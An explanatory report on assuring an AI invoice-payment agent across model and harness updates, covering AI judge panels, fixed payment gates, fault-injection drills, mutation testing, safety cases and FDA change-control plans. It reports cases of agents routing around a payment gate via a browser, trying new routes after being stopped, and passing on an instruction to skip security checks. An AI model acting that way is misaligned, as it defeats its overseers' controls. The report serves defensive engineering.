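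Such overlap appears to be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. More accurate models may therefore be less independent reviewers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that general language models repeated nearly all of one specialised scoring model's confident errors, and that combining the two kinds of model gained little. When He and Yu simulated the extreme case, in which all the reviewers' failures coincide, their diverse panel approved 8.4% of the unsafe changes instead of 0.3%.

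Keeping the reviewer's version fixed doesn't remove the difficulty. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (He and Yu, 2026) examines four AI judges of customer-service conversations and finds that their errors can depend on which agent they are judging. Updating the agent can therefore change how many errors the gate misses, even if the gate stays the same. One judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was more lenient towards a Claude agent's failures, but the test included only two agents, too few to show that judges generally favour their own family. Combining the four judges helped, partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions, but the result depended on how the researchers counted tied votes. The paper advises recalibrating the panel as models change, which gives up the main advantage of a gate that works with any model.

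The owner can get much of the benefit of both approaches by letting the reviewers refuse payments but never approve one that the fixed rules forbid. Wan and colleagues show that this preserves the guarantee, because removing actions from a certified set can't add an unsafe one. If an update weakens the reviewers, the company loses their extra protection, but it still won't pay an unknown account or more than 102% of an order. If the reviewers become too strict, more payments wait for a clerk.

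*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) recommends a similar division of labour for robots and vehicles. Large models can help write specifications and interpret scenes, but an independent check should confirm their output wherever engineers can formally define correctness, and a Simplex monitor should watch the system as it runs.

The guarantee also depends on what changes besides the model. Suppose an update to the harness gives the invoice agent a web browser, and the computer it runs on has a saved password for the bank's website. The agent can now make payments without going through the gate. The owner should compare the agent's tools, passwords and permissions before and after every update, and redo the safety argument if there is any new route to the bank.

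## How can the whole arrangement be tested before it is needed?

Each of the invoice agent's safeguards can pass its own test and work as designed, yet still fail in combination with the others. Suppose the company certifies a new model version, and a day later the audits raise an alarm. The harness goes back to the old version, which reads the invoices correctly. At a quarter to eight, the program that releases payments to the bank compares the running model's fingerprint with the certified one. They don't match, because the certified fingerprint now belongs to the new version. The program therefore releases nothing, and 1,000 late payments cost the company €40,000.

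In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) found a similar conflict in experimental software that carries out an agent's actions on a simulated ticket system. The software marked an action complete only after saving a record as evidence. When Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 runs stayed unresolved. To find such conflicts, the owner has to cause a fault deliberately and watch how the whole system responds.

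### Causing faults on purpose

Engineers can test the arrangement by deliberately causing faults, a practice called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of teams of agents, explains that many real faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the modern practice to Netflix, which caused failures in its live service on purpose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 fault-injection tool that found 20 unknown bugs in six mature distributed systems.

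Most fault injection for language agents has targeted their tools. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used a program placed between the agents and their tools to introduce errors, delays and wrong answers in the proportions found in public bug reports. The agents' average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters handled the faults no better than one with 20 billion. Bug reports over-represent lasting faults, so these conditions were probably harsher than ordinary use.

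Agents handle silent faults less well than visible ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) ran five agent configurations through ten tests of each fault type. On average, they passed 8.6 to 10 of the tests in which a tool visibly failed, but only 4.2 to 5.2 of those in which it returned bad data. A misread invoice resembles bad data in that nothing signals an error.

### Imitating a regression

To imitate a regression, the owner has to weaken the model or what it works with. No single method reproduces every kind of update:

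| What the owner does | Real cause it resembles | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes a smaller or older model | A provider sends requests to a weaker model | An update that raises the average but weakens one skill |
| Compresses the weights | A provider moves the model to cheaper hardware | The larger internal changes that further training causes |
| Fine-tunes away one skill | New weights with a narrow loss | Losses that nobody thought of |
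| Shortens the reasoning | A lower default effort, as in Claude Code | Misreadings that more thought wouldn't fix |
| Removes context | A harness bug that deletes earlier steps | Bugs that need a special trigger, such as an idle hour |
| Corrupts a tool's results | A broken or changed tool | Damage to the model's own judgement |

A drill that compresses the model but doesn't fine-tune it could make a monitor look much more durable than it is. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect, for example, harmful requests or private data. Duan trained the classifiers on two small open models, then updated the models in twelve ways and left the classifiers unchanged. After compression, a classifier's AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, it fell that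 much in 43% to 54% of cases.

Bhardwaj grades the tests by deliberately damaging the agent. The owner makes many altered copies of the agent, each with one change, such as an older model, a missing instruction or a misleading tool description. The mutation score is the share of these copies that the tests detect. If the canary evaluation detects 17 of 20 altered copies of an invoice agent, its score is 85%, and the owner can use the three it missed to decide which tasks to add. A detection counts only if the copy's results differ from the original's by more than the agent's normal variation between runs. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) applies the same idea to the rules that decide which agent may delegate work or use a tool. It points out that a test can run a piece of code without being able to detect a fault in it.

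A company that rents its model can't compress or fine-tune it, but it can change the model's answers on their way to the harness. For instance, a small program could replace €1,100 with €7,100, so the owner knows which readings are wrong. But the model itself still works, so if the harness has it reread the invoice, it will return the right amount and reveal the error, which a model that had really regressed might not do. The program should therefore make the same change on every rereading and delete any request by the model to escalate that invoice. This simulates the worst case, in which the update damages both a skill and the model's ability to detect the loss.

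### A drill for the invoice agent

The drill uses a copy of the system with a simulated bank and old invoices whose amounts are known. Payments wait as drafts for two working days, and clerks audit 270 of the 1,000 daily invoices. The copy's cases arrive in the clerks' normal queue, and the clerks don't know when a drill is running.

1. On Monday morning, the program starts changing the amounts on 30 scans a day, which raises the error rate from 1% to 4%. It doesn't touch the old version's readings.
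2. A separate log records every change and every action by the harness, the clerks and the simulated bank.
3. When an alarm goes off, staff and software respond as they would to a real one.
4. The drill ends when every invoice from the affected days has been settled.
5. In another week, the team repeats the exercise without the fault.

| What the team measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time to detection | An alarm within two working days |
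| Harmful actions before the switch | The simulated bank sends no altered payment |
| False alarms | None in the week without the fault |
| State after recovery | Each invoice is paid once, on hold or with a clerk, and the ledger matches the bank's records |

The audit score described earlier needs about 200 audits on average, or three quarters of a day, to detect this fault. There is still about a 4% chance that no alarm comes within two days.

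The timing of the alarm also determines how long the clerk has to work. Monday's drafts go to the bank at eight on Tuesday evening. A clerk needs two and a half to four hours to settle the 30 to 50 drafts on which the two versions disagree, so an alarm at six that evening meets the first pass mark but leaves too little time. The drill tests whether the harness then holds the unsettled drafts or sends them to the bank.

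The team has to confirm that the fault occurred in each drill, because a drill without one shouldn't count as a success. Iannillo and colleagues switched faults on in 450 runs, but in 55 of them the agent never encountered one, in 17 cases because it didn't use a tool at all. Leaving out those 55 runs raised the measured loss from 60% to 67%.

If an altered payment does get through, the log should show what the agent knew at the time. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents false information in 1,191 runs, for instance by reporting that a flight change had succeeded when it hadn't. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it, but it saw that evidence before first using the information in only 17 of them. An agent that reads a purchase order and ignores it needs better judgement, whereas one that opens the order after scheduling the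 payment may only need its steps reordered.

Staff shouldn't count on a quick diagnosis. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten types of fault into five agent systems and gave the records to language models to diagnose. The best model named the right type in 24.8% of cases, and a bypassed safety check was almost impossible to find from a single record. The drill should therefore test whether staff restrict the agent before they know the cause.

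### Checking the state after recovery

Xu's experiments show why the last pass mark refers to the bank's records as well as the agent's. Xu interrupted actions at fixed points, for example after the ticket system had made a change but before the agent's software had recorded it. A separate record in the ticket system tracked what had really happened.

In 200 tests with crashes and repeated requests, the full set of safeguards produced no duplicate actions, while each of three simpler versions produced 117. Xu then removed the step that looks up the ticket system's state after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the software could no longer determine whether the action had happened. A team that counted only duplicates would have missed this failure.

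With the full set of safeguards, the software also ran at about a seventh of the speed of the version with the fewest. That hardly matters for 1,000 invoices a day, but it could for a busier system, so the drill should run at the normal workload.

Replaying old failures takes less work than a live drill but provides weaker evidence. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) proposes software that stops an agent when its actions contradict its stated intentions or it keeps repeating itself. In tests on recorded runs from four tasks, the software intercepted the violations. But a live agent might try another route after being stopped, and only a live test would reveal that.

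### What a clean record proves

The reasoning behind the canary test with 59 illegible invoices also applies to drills. If the arrangement passes *n* drills in a row, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Thirty drills without a failure support a claim that the arrangement fails at most about 10% of the time, and 300 lower that figure to about 1%. If the arrangement fails once, supporting the 1% claim takes about 475 drills in total.

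On its own, the invoice agent's alarm comes too late in about 4% of drills, so the chance of 300 clean drills is roughly five in a million. Keeping the drafts for three working days instead of two would reduce the rate of late alarms to just under 1%.

Few companies can put their clerks through 300 drills. The owner can run most of them with a program that imitates the clerks' usual speed and error rate, and a few with real clerks, but the 1% figure then applies only to the software.

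The formula also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble the regressions that will occur. Three hundred drills with altered amounts provide no evidence about whether the safeguards would catch an update that makes the agent pay invoices twice. The owner should vary the fault, its size and the time of day, and include faults devised by someone who didn't design the safeguards.

### Which faulty upgrades got through

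Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a complete upgrade process on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. A new version of a skill has to pass four checks before it goes any further:

- Other software can still call it.
- Existing policies still cover everything it may do.
- It behaves much like the old version.
- The system can still recover if it fails.

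It then goes through isolated tests and a shadow run before it takes control, and the system can roll it back afterwards.

The researchers submitted 18 good upgrades and 24 faulty ones. The four checks rejected none of the good upgrades and blocked 18 of the faulty ones: all six that changed the interface, all six that required wider permissions and all six that clearly behaved worse.

The six upgrades that got through were borderline cases, two for each skill. According to the paper, one of each pair made abnormal behaviour slightly more common, just below the level that triggers a rejection. The other slightly weakened recovery, lowering a readiness score from 0.82 to 0.76. It is unknown whether the checks would stop an upgrade that seriously damages recovery, because the experimental plan included two of these per skill but the results list none.

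That gap matters because recovery limits the harm from every other miss. Qin and colleagues report that later stages caught the six borderline upgrades. But in a separate test where conditions changed after activation, rollback restored safe operation in only 79.6% of attempts.

The headline figures are also less certain than they look. The researchers gave all three skills the same set of upgrades, with identical scores, so the 18 good upgrades are only six distinct ones. None of the six was rejected, which is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 39%. Loosening the thresholds by 10% cut the share of faulty upgrades blocked from 75% to 37.5%, while tightening them by 10% raised it to 100%, so the result depends heavily on how close the researchers placed their faults to the thresholds. In another test, with three sets of operating rules, the paper reports a "false accept rate" of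 54% to 64% but attributes it to stricter rules rejecting more upgrades, including good ones. If that explanation is right, the process can also be far too strict.

The shadow run found 40% of the regressions caught before activation, including every case in which the new version kept retrying. The isolated tests missed all of these retry cases.

### Assembling the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. It divides one overall claim into smaller ones and links each to its evidence. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster. For the invoice agent, the overall claim might be that wrong payments will cost the company no more than a stated amount per year. The last two columns of the table show what the owner must do after each kind of update:

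| Claim | Evidence | New model, same harness | Same model, new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment goes to an unknown account or exceeds 102% of an order | Proof of the gate's rules and a list of all routes to the bank | Keep | Check every route again |
| The agent misreads about 1% of invoices | Canary evaluation | Repeat | Repeat |
| The competence check catches 90% of misreadings | Test runs with known answers | Repeat | Repeat |
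| A decline triggers an alarm in time | Audit rate, healthy error rate and drills | Measure the error rate again | Repeat the drills |
| The fallback leaves no wrong or duplicate payments | Drills | Repeat, because the "previous version" is now a different model | Repeat |
| Clerks can settle the escalated cases in time | Workload records | Measure again | Measure again |

Only the first claim still holds for a new model without further work, because the proof for the gate doesn't depend on the model. This is a good reason to base the claims about the worst losses on the gate. The other evidence is still useful after an update, since it shows what the old version could do and where to look first. Repairs can also take little effort. In one set of tests, Duan restored all 111 classifiers that needed repair by realigning them with the updated model, without any new labelled examples.

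A safety case also needs an expiry rule. The case can lapse when the model's fingerprint changes, and the harness then limits the agent to drafts until someone renews the evidence.

Agents that can change themselves are harder to test. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, warn that earlier test results may no longer hold if a system can revise the process that improves it. They describe an experiment in which misleading test tasks led one agent to give another a lasting instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code, even after further improvement on clean tasks. If the invoice agent can edit its own stored rules, the safety case has to cover those edits, and the agent must not be able to change the tests used to judge it.

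### How medicine agrees on changes in advance

Repeating a full approval for every update would be slow, a problem medical regulators have faced for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the FDA recommends that the plan include the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce the changes it covers without a new application for each.

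The FDA released the final guidance on 4 December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). Baumhardt notes in *Small Change* (2025) that it widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners. Before each release, the company must test the new version on 2,000 images that it hasn't used in training. The new version must find at least 95% of the fractures, both overall and for each type of scanner. If it fails, hospitals keep the old version. A version that also marks possible tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

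Under such plans, the regulator doesn't review each covered version before patients encounter it, so much depends on the maker's own tests. A maker that retrains after every failure and tests on the same images may eventually pass by luck, as a faulty invoice agent could if staff kept repeating its canary test. If the plan also allows each version to be one point worse than the one before, the fifth update can be five points worse than the original. A well-written plan therefore requires fresh test images and a comparison with the version the regulator originally reviewed.

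The plan also covers only changes that the maker foresaw and controls. This is a bigger problem for a company that rents its model, because the provider decides when to change it. The owner of the invoice agent can still write a similar plan for its own use:

| Change | Required tests | If a test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the system prompt | Canary evaluation | Restore the old prompt |
| New model version that the owner chooses | Canary evaluation, new thresholds and a set of drills | Stay on the old version |
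| Change by the provider without notice | The same tests, with the agent limited to drafts meanwhile | Move to another model or keep the agent limited to drafts |
| New tool or password that could reach the bank | New safety case | Remove the tool or password |

The change in the third row matters most because it is the only one that reaches the live agent before the owner has tested anything. At least one drill should therefore involve changing the model without telling the staff, to check that the harness limits the agent to drafts without their help.
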